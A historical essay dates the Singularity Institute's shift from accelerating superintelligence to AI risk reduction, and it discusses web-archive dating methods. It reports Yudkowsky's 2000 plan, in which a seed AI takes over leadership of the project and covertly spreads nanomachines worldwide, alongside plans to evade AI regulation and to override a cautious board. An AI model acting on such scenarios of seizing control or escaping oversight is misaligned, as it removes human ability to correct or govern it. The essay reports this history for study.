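# When the Singularity Institute turned from hastening the Singularity to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI: the public record, 2000 to 2008

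## The Singularity Institute and the question of when its purpose changed

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit organisation, set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and works on the dangers of such machines. Since 2024 it has argued for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its purpose, or at least its stated purpose, has therefore changed, and histories of the institute usually date the change to 2005.

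Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000, though some accounts name only the two men. Yudkowsky, then twenty, did its research. Brian was an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine was his wife. All three belonged to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed how technology might help humans overcome their biological limits. That September, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list in *Introducing another Atkins* that she had met her husband there, had moved to the United States in July, and was now a director of the institute. Brian also signed his messages as a director, and Yudkowsky signed his as research fellow.

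The institute stayed small for years. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, the founders set it up in Atlanta, Georgia, and it existed mainly online. It hired its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, only in March 2004, and named a second researcher that June. A three-month appeal for donations later that year raised $35,000. In February 2005 the institute, which in practice meant Emerson and Yudkowsky, moved to Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky was therefore its only researcher for almost four years, and what it published about AI was largely what he believed at the time. This makes the record easier to follow than a large organisation's, but a change in his views can look like a change in the institute's policy.

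The present name dates from January 2013, when Singularity University had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI (2013), the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations, a reason unrelated to any change of purpose.

### Four terms

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". AI was only one way of getting there. Nova (2004), in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reproduced a description by the institute that also mentions enhancing the human brain and connecting it directly to computers. The definition therefore covers both an implant that made its wearer a better physicist than any human could be and a program that out-thought every engineer alive. The word comes from physics, where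 models break down at the centre of a black hole. In the institute's view, our picture of the future breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than ours.

Other people use "Singularity" for the quickening pace of technical change in general. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter he had written to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* the year before, objecting that this was not the historical meaning. The looser sense spread anyway. The description of a 2006 conference that the institute co-sponsored, quoted in the Fight Aging! blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, calls the Singularity a period of very rapid technological change. When the institute's founders wrote in early documents of reaching the Singularity sooner, they meant bringing a smarter-than-human mind into existence sooner, not just supporting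 technical progress in general.

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence. It can start out much less intelligent than a person. Suppose a program is good at finding faults in computer code and very little else. The program is itself made of code, so it can find and fix its own faults. The repaired version is slightly better at this and finds faults that the first version missed, and so on. The nearest thing to a seed AI that Yudkowsky could point to in 2000 was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in areas from game-playing to chip design. On his personal website, Yudkowsky credits the statistician I. J. Good with naming the runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

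Friendly AI is the institute's name for AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term to describe what an AI does, without specifying how it works internally. One of his illustrations is an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side causes fewer. The demanding requirement is that the AI stay Friendly as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky compared the designer's task to building a bridge for tanks, which a minivan can also cross safely, whereas a bridge built for minivans may not hold a tank. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly with enormous power should be safe directing traffic, but one that is safe directing traffic may not stay Friendly with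 enormous power.

Unfriendly AI is advanced AI whose goals lead it to harm humanity, whether or not anyone intended this. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gives the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples. A more useful example is the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, Yudkowsky's name for a story he remembered hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, which kills everyone even though neither the AI nor anyone else in the story is malicious. Yudkowsky did not see the story as a reason for despair. He observed that everyone who hears it recognises at once that the AI has behaved badly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement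 might need no special restraints.

### Why speed and safety looked like one project

Yudkowsky took the Riemann story seriously, but he argued at length in *Creating Friendly AI* that AI should arrive sooner rather than later, even though the story might seem to be a reason to delay it as long as possible.

Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could stop AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies, an idea known as relinquishment. Yudkowsky replied that there was no "we" able to make such a decision. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI research, he argued, computers would keep getting faster, and AI would come within reach of the countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He challenged anyone who disagreed to try relinquishing nuclear weapons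 first, since they have few civilian uses.

He also thought that much would depend on the first seed AI to succeed. He expected a fast takeoff, in which the AI keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent and has mastered advanced technologies, including nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). The first such AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If it was Friendly, it could develop the dangerous technologies safely and help humanity survive them. A bad first AI would be unlikely to reform. Yudkowsky illustrates this on his website with the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want anyone killed. A mind able to rewrite itself would likewise tend to keep the goals it started with.

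If both beliefs are true, trying to prevent superintelligence is a waste of effort, but people can still influence who builds the first one and what goals it has. A group that cares about Friendliness then has a reason to hurry, since a less careful group may also be working on one.

Yudkowsky argued that waiting also carried risks. As computers improve, a researcher needs to be less clever to build an AI, because raw computing power can substitute for insight. Faster computers do not obviously make it easier to make the AI Friendly, which depends on understanding and design. In 2001, he thought building an AI was still the harder task, and anyone capable of it could probably make it Friendly as well. But if computers improved for long enough, people would be able to build an AI without being able to make it safe, and someone with enough computing power might even create one by accident.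 He concluded that it would be best to build a Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough for any AI.

Yudkowsky's concern about nanotechnology supported the same conclusion. He feared that someone would use it for weapons, and he argued that AI should come first because a Friendly AI would do more to reduce that danger than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI.

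Finally, Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort required for the rest of the AI. If so, a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. But he acknowledged that with a great surplus of computing power, researchers could breed AIs by brute trial and error instead of designing them, and careless projects would then pull ahead. He wrote that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

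Yudkowsky's reasoning rested on a way of comparing risks, which he illustrated with invented numbers. One policy gives a 5% chance of escaping danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction. Under the other, the risk is always 20%. The first policy's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times as high, though many people would feel drawn to it because it offers a way out. Yudkowsky saw giving up AI as a policy of the first kind and quickly building a Friendly AI as one of the second.

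Much of the argument rests on the estimate that Friendliness requires little effort. If making an AI safe is harder than making it work, a group that hurries may be the first to build an unsafe one. Waiting also gives people time to think, and Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory of Friendliness with "time and experience". Whether delay helps or hurts then depends on whether the theory or the hardware advances faster, and he had no measurement of how fast the theory was progressing or how much work remained.

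A reader called Kip raised a simpler objection in the comments on Fight Aging! in 2006. Kip granted that a careful group has a reason to reach the Singularity before a careless one, but asked why anyone who expected it to go badly would work to bring it closer. At best, Kip thought, nobody could tell whether it was better to hasten or delay it. Emerson answered for the institute that its purpose would be clearer if Kip read "Singularity" on its website as "Friendly AI". Kip did this and still found no hint of reluctance in the text.

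### What depends on the date

According to the common account of the institute's history, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded it to accelerate the development of AI, but Yudkowsky then came to see superintelligence as a danger. In this account, the institute began to concentrate on reducing that risk in 2005, the year it moved to Silicon Valley.

*Creating Friendly AI* appeared in June 2001, so the institute was publishing on the danger well before 2005. That alone does not refute the account, because people who accept the argument for hurrying can spend years both worrying about AI and wanting it sooner. Their purpose changes when they give up one or the other.

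The evidence from 2000 does not fit easily with the view that the institute was concerned about AI from the beginning and only ever wanted speed as a means to a safe outcome. On that view, the institute changed only its wording, or its judgement about tactics, and MIRI's present call for a halt serves the same end as the founding did. But in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued for haste because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to destroy humanity, and he saw AI as the way to win. When a member of the Extropians list asked whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity and find ways to cope with it, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, quoted the answer with approval.

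Those statements fit better with an institute that replaced its original aim with another. If that is what happened, the people who now warn most loudly about superintelligence first tried to build it and then concluded that they had been wrong, and it is worth knowing what persuaded them and when. The concern may instead have grown gradually, with safety first a feature of the design, then a condition for building anything, and finally the institute's main business. In that case, no single year would mark the change. On his website, Yudkowsky calls nearly everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That cutoff is three years earlier than the date in the common account, although he does not say there which of his views he had dropped.

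We can choose between these readings by putting the institute's statements in date order. Besides the texts already named, they include two announcements by Yudkowsky from before the founding, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) and *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000). They also include two later mailings from the institute, *The SIAI Voice* (2004) and *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a fundraising notice.

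| Date | Document | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2000 | Announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* | Yudkowsky |
| 18 May 2000 | Announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* | Yudkowsky |
| 3 September 2000 | Mailing-list message on the institute's purpose | Yudkowsky, quoted by Atkins |
| 3 May 2001 | Introductory article on KurzweilAI.net | *What is Friendly AI?* |
| 15 June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | Yudkowsky |
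| 26 April 2004 | The institute's description of itself | Quoted by Nova |
| 18 May 2004 | Bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* | Singularity Institute |
| August 2005 | Fundraising notice | Singularity Institute |
| Spring 2006 | Emerson's exchange with Kip | Fight Aging! |

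## What would count as a change, and how to date a document

Putting the institute's statements in date order helps only if they are comparable. A home page and a technical paper from the same month can differ so much in tone that they seem to come from two organisations. Some dates are also less certain than they look, because the institute rewrote its web pages and several of its papers and messages survive in later, altered copies.

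### Four questions to ask of every text

1. Does the author want the Singularity sooner?
2. Which danger does the author name: nanotechnology, delay, or AI itself?
3. What work does the institute promise: building AI, making AI safe, or warning others?
4. How prominent is the text: a home page, a technical paper, or a message to a mailing list?

A reader can easily answer yes to the first question too often, because people can expect or want the Singularity without wanting it sooner. Nova quoted the institute in April 2004 as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". An institute with that aim clearly wants a Singularity, but it might be willing to wait fifty years for a good one. To count as acceleration language, a passage has to mention speed or at least treat waiting as harmful.

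The second question is which danger a document describes, because some warnings are arguments for haste. Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology in 2000 was a reason to build AI faster. Someone who thinks that more people die with every year of delay will also want to hurry. A warning about AI itself would mark a turn towards the institute's later concerns, although it can also accompany haste, as when Yudkowsky argued for building AI before careless rivals did.

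The answers to the third question overlap, since anyone who promises to build a Friendly AI is promising both to build AI and to make it safe. A clearer sign of change would be a promise of safety research with no plan to build an AI. But an institute can change its work while keeping its purpose. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a new website and a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. A month earlier, MIRI had told its supporters that its mission "of course, remains the same". Those statements show how the institute saw itself in 2013 and are little evidence of what its founders wanted in 2000.

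Prominence matters because an organisation wants strangers to read its home page first, while a message to a mailing list may be one person's remark in an argument. When Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 2000 that the institute was there "to build the superintelligence", he was answering people who already knew him, and he might have put it differently to a newspaper. If we compared that message with a polished introduction from 2005, we could mistake a difference in audience for a change of purpose. It is fairer to compare a home page with a later home page, or a bulletin with a later bulletin.

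### Three dates

The question of when the institute turned to AI risk could refer to any of these dates:

- when risk language first appears in anything the institute published
- when risk language leads the main self-description, on the home page or the page about the institute
- when acceleration language disappears

The first mention of safety and the last mention of speed can be years apart. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) includes an extract from the institute's FAQ. In it, the institute wrote that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and in the same sentence recommended Friendly AI as the way to protect the Singularity's integrity. So in May 2004 the institute was already writing about safety while still writing about speed.

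If the institute replaced its original aim, the three dates should fall close together. If concern about risk grew gradually, the dates should be spread out, with a long period in which both kinds of language appear. If the founders always wanted speed only for the sake of safety, risk language should be prominent from the start.

Gaps in the record make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the institute first warned about AI in 2001 and last called for haste in 2007, but the surviving documents contain no warning before 2003 and no call for haste after 2004. The warnings and the calls for haste would then seem to overlap for one year instead of six. A newly found document can only move the first known warning earlier or the last known call for haste later. Old pages that stay online have the opposite effect, because they can make an abandoned idea seem current.

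### What an archived page can prove

The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, is the obvious place to look for old home pages. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save copies. Each copy's address contains a fourteen-digit code for when it was saved, so 20110722000449 means 00:04:49 on 22 July 2011.

An archive capture proves that a page existed by that date, but the page may be much older. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million image addresses in the Wayback Machine and found capture dates for only 22.7% of them. Even for those, it treated the earliest capture as the latest possible creation date.

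In *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013), SalahEldeen and Nelson tested several ways of dating web pages on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they already knew. Web archives supplied a date for 578 of them, a little under half. An archive's first capture can come anywhere from a few hours to more than a year after a page appears. Most of the test pages came from news sites, blogs and social media, so the proportions may differ for a small nonprofit's website in 2000.

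Archives alone were not enough, so SalahEldeen and Nelson also looked for traces of a page elsewhere, such as the first link to it. For the institute's pages, the best traces are mailing-list announcements. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced on 1 October that two new introductions, "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity", had just gone live, and that the institute had taken down the outdated introduction they replaced. His message dates both changes more precisely than archive captures usually could.

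Most edits leave no such trace. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson listed the page about the institute as updated and invited supporters to read about its mission there, but didn't say what had changed. To find out, a historian would need captures from before and after the edit. If a phrase is missing from a March capture and present in a November one, someone added it during those eight months.

Links on archived pages can also mislead. According to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, if the archive has no copy of the linked page from the same time, the reader gets the nearest available date, and may even get the live page. Someone who starts on a home page from 2001 could end up reading a mission statement from 2004. Readers can check for this by looking at the date code in the address of each page they open.

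A single archived page can mix material from different times. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) found that the images and other files embedded in a page can come from several years before or after the page's capture date. A slogan in a banner image is therefore weaker evidence of what the page said on that date than the same slogan in the page's text. A guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends the Wayback Machine's "About this Capture" feature for checking the separate dates.

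### What a missing capture shows

A page may have existed even if the Wayback Machine has no copy of it. According to the Boston College law library's guide *Using Archived Web Content in Your Research*, the crawler can miss pages that no other page links to, and site owners can block it entirely.

An owner's request can also remove captures that already exist. Nanni (2016), in *Reconstructing a website's lost past*, tried to study the University of Bologna's website and found that the Wayback Machine had excluded it since 2002. The archive's message implied that someone had asked for this, but the team running the site had made no such request and knew of nobody who had. The main site became available again only in April 2015. Until then, a historian relying on the Wayback Machine alone would have found no home page for the university, though many of its departments' pages were there.

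Nanni filled the gap with newspaper reports, screenshots kept by the university's staff, and captures from a Danish archive. Protesters made the most complete copy of the home page's layout from the period when they cloned it in 2007 to campaign against a system of course credits. The Wayback Machine had saved the clone but excluded the original. Outsiders' copies can help with the institute's website too. Nova's post was only recommending the institute to blog readers, but it shows what the institute was telling the public by 26 April 2004.

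A page's absence from the web archive is not evidence that the institute never published it or later hid it, but anyone who quotes the page needs another source for the wording. A gap is more informative when the surrounding pages survive. For example, if an archived menu from June 2001 listed every section of the site and had no entry for AI safety, the institute was probably not promoting a safety section that month, though it could have been preparing one.

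### Old pages and new copies

The institute was still using one of its 2002 introductions, "Why Work Toward the Singularity", seven years later. In *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a writer on the blog Technology Liberation Front recommended it from the suggested reading for that year's conference. A page may stay online only because nobody took it down, but the organisers chose to put this one on a reading list, so they presumably still thought it worth reading. They might not have written the same essay in 2009, however, so it is primarily evidence of the institute's position in 2002.

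Later copies can cause the opposite mistake by making an old text look new. The PDF of *Creating Friendly AI* now in circulation has the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute on its title page, and its suggested citation gives the date as 15 June 2001 and the place of publication as San Francisco. But the institute was still in Atlanta in June 2001, and even after it moved west in 2005, Emerson lived in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. A reader who trusted the imprint might think the book was written in the California years, and take it as support for the view that the institute discovered the dangers of AI after the move.

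Other details show when someone prepared the PDF. The contact address uses intelligence.org, a domain the institute moved to only in February 2013. Some links lead to July 2011 captures of the institute's old site, and one reference has an access date of 24 November 2012. The references also include a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although the book came out in 2001. Someone therefore revised at least the references and addresses. The main text still calls the book a Singularity Institute publication, which suggests that the editors left the argument mostly unchanged, but only a comparison with the 2001 web version could prove it.

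In the PDF of the institute's book on Friendly AI, the version history at the back is more useful for dating than the title page. Yudkowsky put an unfinished section on Friendly AI online on 16 January 2001, but no page on the institute's website linked to it, so a crawler could easily have missed it. He added the link on 18 April, when he began circulating a version for comment, and launched version 1.0 on 15 June. Any of these could be the book's date, depending on what counts as publication. April is the best date for the institute's own position, because Yudkowsky changed the copyright line from his own name to the institute's at that point. Any particular sentence could still be later than April, since he kept adding material until three days before the launch.

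Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, but the surviving copy is a revision from April 2001, with later notes describing much of it as obsolete. Its wording is therefore not always good evidence of what he thought before the institute existed.

Even a dated message may not be exactly what its author sent. The archived copy of the May 2004 bulletin has intelligence.org in every address, including Emerson's own, almost nine years before the institute moved to that domain. According to a line at the bottom, software generated the page on 17 July 2013, and someone had evidently replaced the old domain throughout. Yudkowsky's message about the site upgrade, in a different archive whose page dates from November 2002, still has the original singinst.org. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the bulletin's arguments.

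Catalogues can get a date wrong. One online bibliography lists the Singularity Institute's *About SIAI* under 2000, the year the institute was founded. The abstract, which the bibliography labels as AI-generated, describes an institute that runs conferences and studies "existential risks from anticipated technologies". The institute did not hold its first Singularity Summit until 2006, so whoever compiled the entry probably mistook the founding year for the date of the page. Accepting that date would make it seem that the institute had its later purpose from its first year. Yudkowsky commits a similar but harmless anachronism when he writes on his website of the time when "the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded", using a name the institute adopted more than twelve years later.

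### Which sources to trust for what

The table ranks the sources by how directly they can show what the institute said about its own purpose at a given time.

| Kind of source | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of the home page or the page about the institute | What the public could read there by that day | The words may be years older |
| Form 990 | What the institute told the tax authorities about its purpose for that year | Short, and easy to copy from year to year |
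| Bulletin or announcement in the institute's name | What it told supporters on that day | Small audience, and later archives can alter details |
| Dated quotation by an outsider, such as Nova's | That the institute had published the words by that day | The outsider chose the extract |
| Reissued paper or book | What the institute argued, and roughly when | An editor may have changed the text |
| Message from a member to a mailing list | What that person thought on that day | The institute may not have agreed |
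| Encyclopedia article or later recollection | What its writers believed about the institute | Later views can colour the account |

The ranking would be different for other questions. Yudkowsky's mailing-list messages are better evidence of his private reasons in 2000 than a tax return is. A technical paper is as good as a home page for finding when risk language first appeared, provided the date is reliable.

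Two sources from the same month can also disagree without either being wrong. Three weeks after Nova's post, the bulletin described the institute as a nonprofit "for the pursuit of Friendly AI and responsible intelligence enhancement". The descriptions probably differ because Nova copied an older page, while Emerson wrote a new description for the bulletin. The institute is unlikely to have changed its purpose in those three weeks.

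### The encyclopedia article of November 2005

On 1 November 2005, a blog copied a Wikipedia article under the title *Yudkowsky*. The article is a good test of the method because it dates from the year in which the institute supposedly changed. The latest event it mentions is a staff member's move to California in August 2005, so it must have reached this form between August and the start of November. Individual sentences may be older, and the earlier versions kept by Wikipedia could show when each was added.

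The article gives no sign that the institute wanted the Singularity sooner. It says that a singularity is "likely to occur" and that the outcome depends heavily on the structure of the first AI to exceed human intelligence. A search for "accelerating" would find several matches, but all of them refer to a talk, a conference or the foundation behind it. The strongest hint of impatience is the statement that altruistic AI offers better prospects than any other project for dealing with disease, poverty and hunger. If so, delay would do harm, but the article does not draw that conclusion.

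According to the article, the institute's main donors see "rogue AI" as a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons, which reverses the order of Yudkowsky's fears in *The Plan to Singularity*. The closest the article comes to attributing such a fear to the founders is a remark that they had long discussed the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence before setting up the institute. That remark describes 2000 but was written later, so it can't show that the founders used those words at the time.

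In this article, the institute's first goal is to develop a theory of Friendly AI and turn it into software, which it tentatively plans to write in C++ or Java. Its second goal is to encourage public discussion of moral AI. The institute still intends to build an AI, and safety is part of the design.

The article states the goal of Friendly AI in its opening sentence. Its starkest warning about AI, a comparison between rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction, comes much further down, in a section on the early years. This description of the institute therefore opened with safety by the autumn of 2005, but that doesn't establish when safety began to come first, since an article from 2003 might have opened in the same way.

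It is harder to tell whether these words can be treated as the institute's own. Anyone could edit Wikipedia, and the blog's copy does not name the writers. Some of them seem to have been close to the institute, because they knew that its funding had doubled every year and which programming languages it was considering, and they praised its "strong showing" at a conference. But they also called the founders' belief in seed AI "controversial", and their account sometimes differs from the institute's own records. They wrote that the institute hired Emerson on 11 March 2004, but according to the bulletin, it had announced the appointment a week earlier.

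A later version shows how much such an article can change. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), which another blog copied that April, says the founders set up the institute "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and to raise awareness of AI's dangers and benefits. The editors had made public warning part of the original purpose. They had also changed the reason given for the end of Flare, a programming language that the institute started in 2001 and soon abandoned. In the 2005 article, the institute dropped Flare after deciding that inventing a new language showed ignorance of the theory behind AI. In the 2011 version, it did so because "more focus was put on the problem of Friendly AI". A reader with only the later version could take the end of Flare as evidence of an early turn to safety.

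The 2011 article had a request for more citations at the top, and the blog's copy of the 2005 article has no citations beyond its links. The earlier article is therefore good evidence of what an interested reader could learn about the institute in late 2005. It can support a dated statement from the institute that makes the same point, but if the institute's own statements from those months differ from the article, they should take precedence.

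## The founding plans of 2000

Yudkowsky was planning a Singularity Institute at least nine months before it existed. In an October mailing-list post, *&gt;H*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the future he hoped for. In July 2007, an organisation called the Singularity Institute would ask to borrow the planet's spare computer time for a day, and the next day it would announce that it was testing an AI. The press release would be full of jargon, and nobody would mention the Singularity.

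Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, had already announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians", whose common interest was bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He barred members from debating whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss ethics back to the Extropians.

*The Plan to Singularity* followed on 1 January 2000. When Yudkowsky announced it, he gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". The single-file version was 403 kilobytes, enough for a short book.

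The surviving copy is the revision of April 2001. Yudkowsky labelled the notes he added after the institute's founding, and they refer to the institute as something that exists, whereas in the rest of the text he is still working out how to set one up. The section titles match the ones he listed on 1 January, and he gives another organisation's staff numbers as of "now, in 1999", a phrase he would probably have changed if he had rewritten the text in 2001. The main text is therefore probably close to what readers saw in January, although he could have altered individual sentences in any of the revisions.

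### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, so he saw the plan as a race. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He defined success as the existence of at least one being of greater-than-human intelligence with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as anything that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

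He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses of nanotechnology as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else from getting it, and then use it for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanotechnological weapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. This threat set the pace for the whole plan, but he admitted that he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one.

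To compare deadlines, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started with 2015, which Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist, had predicted in 1995. He revised this to an even chance by 2012 after considering other experts' guesses and recent developments, then to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment.

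At that rate, AI would arrive ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought people could close the gap, because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he ruled it out as a way to beat nanotechnology. The 2010 target was a deadline set by nanotechnology, and he did not present it as the most likely date for AI. He preferred 2005 because the deadline might come sooner than expected. But his schedule hardly allowed for 2005. He expected to need four years just to attract a substantial number of users to the early software, and conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

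In an appendix, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers the chance of war to 20% and the chance of the Singularity to 45%. If the war is as bad as the Singularity is good, the second action is better, because it scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 and the first scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

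The example treats every Singularity as equally good, but some might kill everyone. If hurrying raised the chance of a Singularity from 50% to 60%, but careless work raised the share that go wrong from 10% to 30%, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 45% to 42%. Whether to hurry would then depend on how much hurrying damaged the AI's design. Yudkowsky did not make this calculation. He wrote that he did not think we could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

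Yudkowsky came closest to considering the problem in a passage about uploading. Some people preferred uploading to AI because they thought minds that started out human would be nicer. He doubted that the starting point made a difference. He argued that even if it did, nobody should sabotage AI projects to help uploading, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

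Yudkowsky therefore saw anything that slowed AI down as a threat. He wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if those attempts succeeded. He wanted the project to keep backups in several countries, be prepared to move to Australia or China, and bear in mind that it might have to go underground. The institute now campaigns for the kind of ban he was planning to evade. He also worried that patents would slow AI down. If a company patented an algorithm that any mind would need, the patent would last twenty years, and he thought nanotechnological war would probably come before it expired.

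Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race to nanotechnology. He wanted to have a seed AI already designed that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible, using brute force to make up for its lack of intelligence. He also proposed stations in space where some people could survive a war. He suggested that after a nuclear war, survivors in Australia might rebuild civilisation and face the same race again, so someone should preserve the knowledge of AI for them.

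He had another reason for hurrying, unrelated to nanotechnological weapons. About 150,000 people died every day, and he expected the Singularity to stop this, so delay would mean more deaths.

### From a programming language to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky did not think that any single project with a realistic budget could build a mind. He proposed to start an industry that would do most of the work, much as people all over the world had filled the Web with content after a few developers created its basic standards.

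The first product would be Flare, a programming language whose programs an AI could easily read and annotate. A free, open-source AI framework called Aicore would follow, and businesses would use it to find bugs and write software more cheaply. Companies would have a financial reason to improve it, and volunteers would write modules to help it understand particular subjects. Eventually Aicore would understand programs well enough to translate them from any language into Flare, and from Flare into fast machine code. It could then start optimising its own code.

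Yudkowsky expected this to produce a very efficient program that still lacked creativity. A final research project would turn it into a true seed AI, which he called Elisson. When Elisson showed signs that it could surpass human intelligence, the institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. Elisson would rapidly become more intelligent than any human and take over leadership of the project. It would then use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky guessed would take a couple of days. Tiny machines would secretly spread across the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

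He estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He thought that with between $100 million and $1 billion it should definitely be able to reach the Singularity, and might beat the nanotechnology deadline.

### What the AI would want

The plan devotes much more space to how to program Elisson than to what Elisson would try to do. Yudkowsky wrote that Elisson's designers would explain "better thinking" to it as a goal, meaning it should get better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. They would give it "a clearly defined goal of self-enhancement", and it would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

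An AI with only these goals could easily end up like the one in the Riemann hypothesis story, since a machine whose goal is to think better can always use more computers. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected Elisson to protect humanity and end death. The main text of the chapter describing this gives no reason why it would do either.

Yudkowsky did plan some precautions. The second version of Aicore would let AIs all over the world share what they had learned. Because these AIs could improve themselves, he thought it was time to start planning for the possibility that one would take off, so he wanted that version to have a provisional set of goals, called an "Interim Goal System". By the third version, the goal system was supposed to be safe and have almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI. He had been thinking about interim goals since at least September 1998, when he listed a chapter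 called "Interim Goal Systems" in the contents of his first paper on seed AI.

The plan's strongest warning about AI concerns AI short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined a stage before the Singularity when AI had taken over most ordinary programming and people gave computers instructions in plain language. He wrote that this "could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology", but declined to explain in public what could go wrong. In another chapter he warned that AI could cause mass unemployment if it raised productivity too quickly, and he wanted the institute to avoid speeding up uses that would do this. In both cases the trouble would come from spreading limited AI through an unprepared economy. He advised leaving such uses alone and continuing towards superintelligence.

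In his account of how to run the institute, Yudkowsky worried more about the people in charge than about the AI. In what he called his nightmare scenario, Elisson is ready to run, but the board of directors loses its nerve or demands "unworkable Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction obey built-in rules against harming people. Yudkowsky had rejected such rules by 1998, when the contents list of his first paper on seed AI included the heading "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws".

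He wanted whoever knew the most about the AI to choose its goals. Such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", he wrote, "and that's enough for me". The remark shows that he knew a bad choice of goals could be fatal, but he thought expertise was enough protection. He accepted that engineers might make mistakes, but thought that making the AI's goals a political question would be more dangerous. As a last defence against interference, the engineers could take the open-source code and start another institute.

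In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a companion text, Yudkowsky (2000) also worried about how people would react. He predicted that the transition to superintelligence would be a "madhouse" if it happened in public and took longer than a few milliseconds.

### What the institute changed

The plan was out of date within months. On 18 May 2000, Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a much-revised paper on how to build a seed AI, writing "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He asked readers to tell their friends and mentioned no dangers, but the announcement is only a few lines long, so this is weak evidence that he saw none. The 1998 paper included a chapter on the AI's goals, and the new one may have too, but a search for the May 2000 version found no copy.

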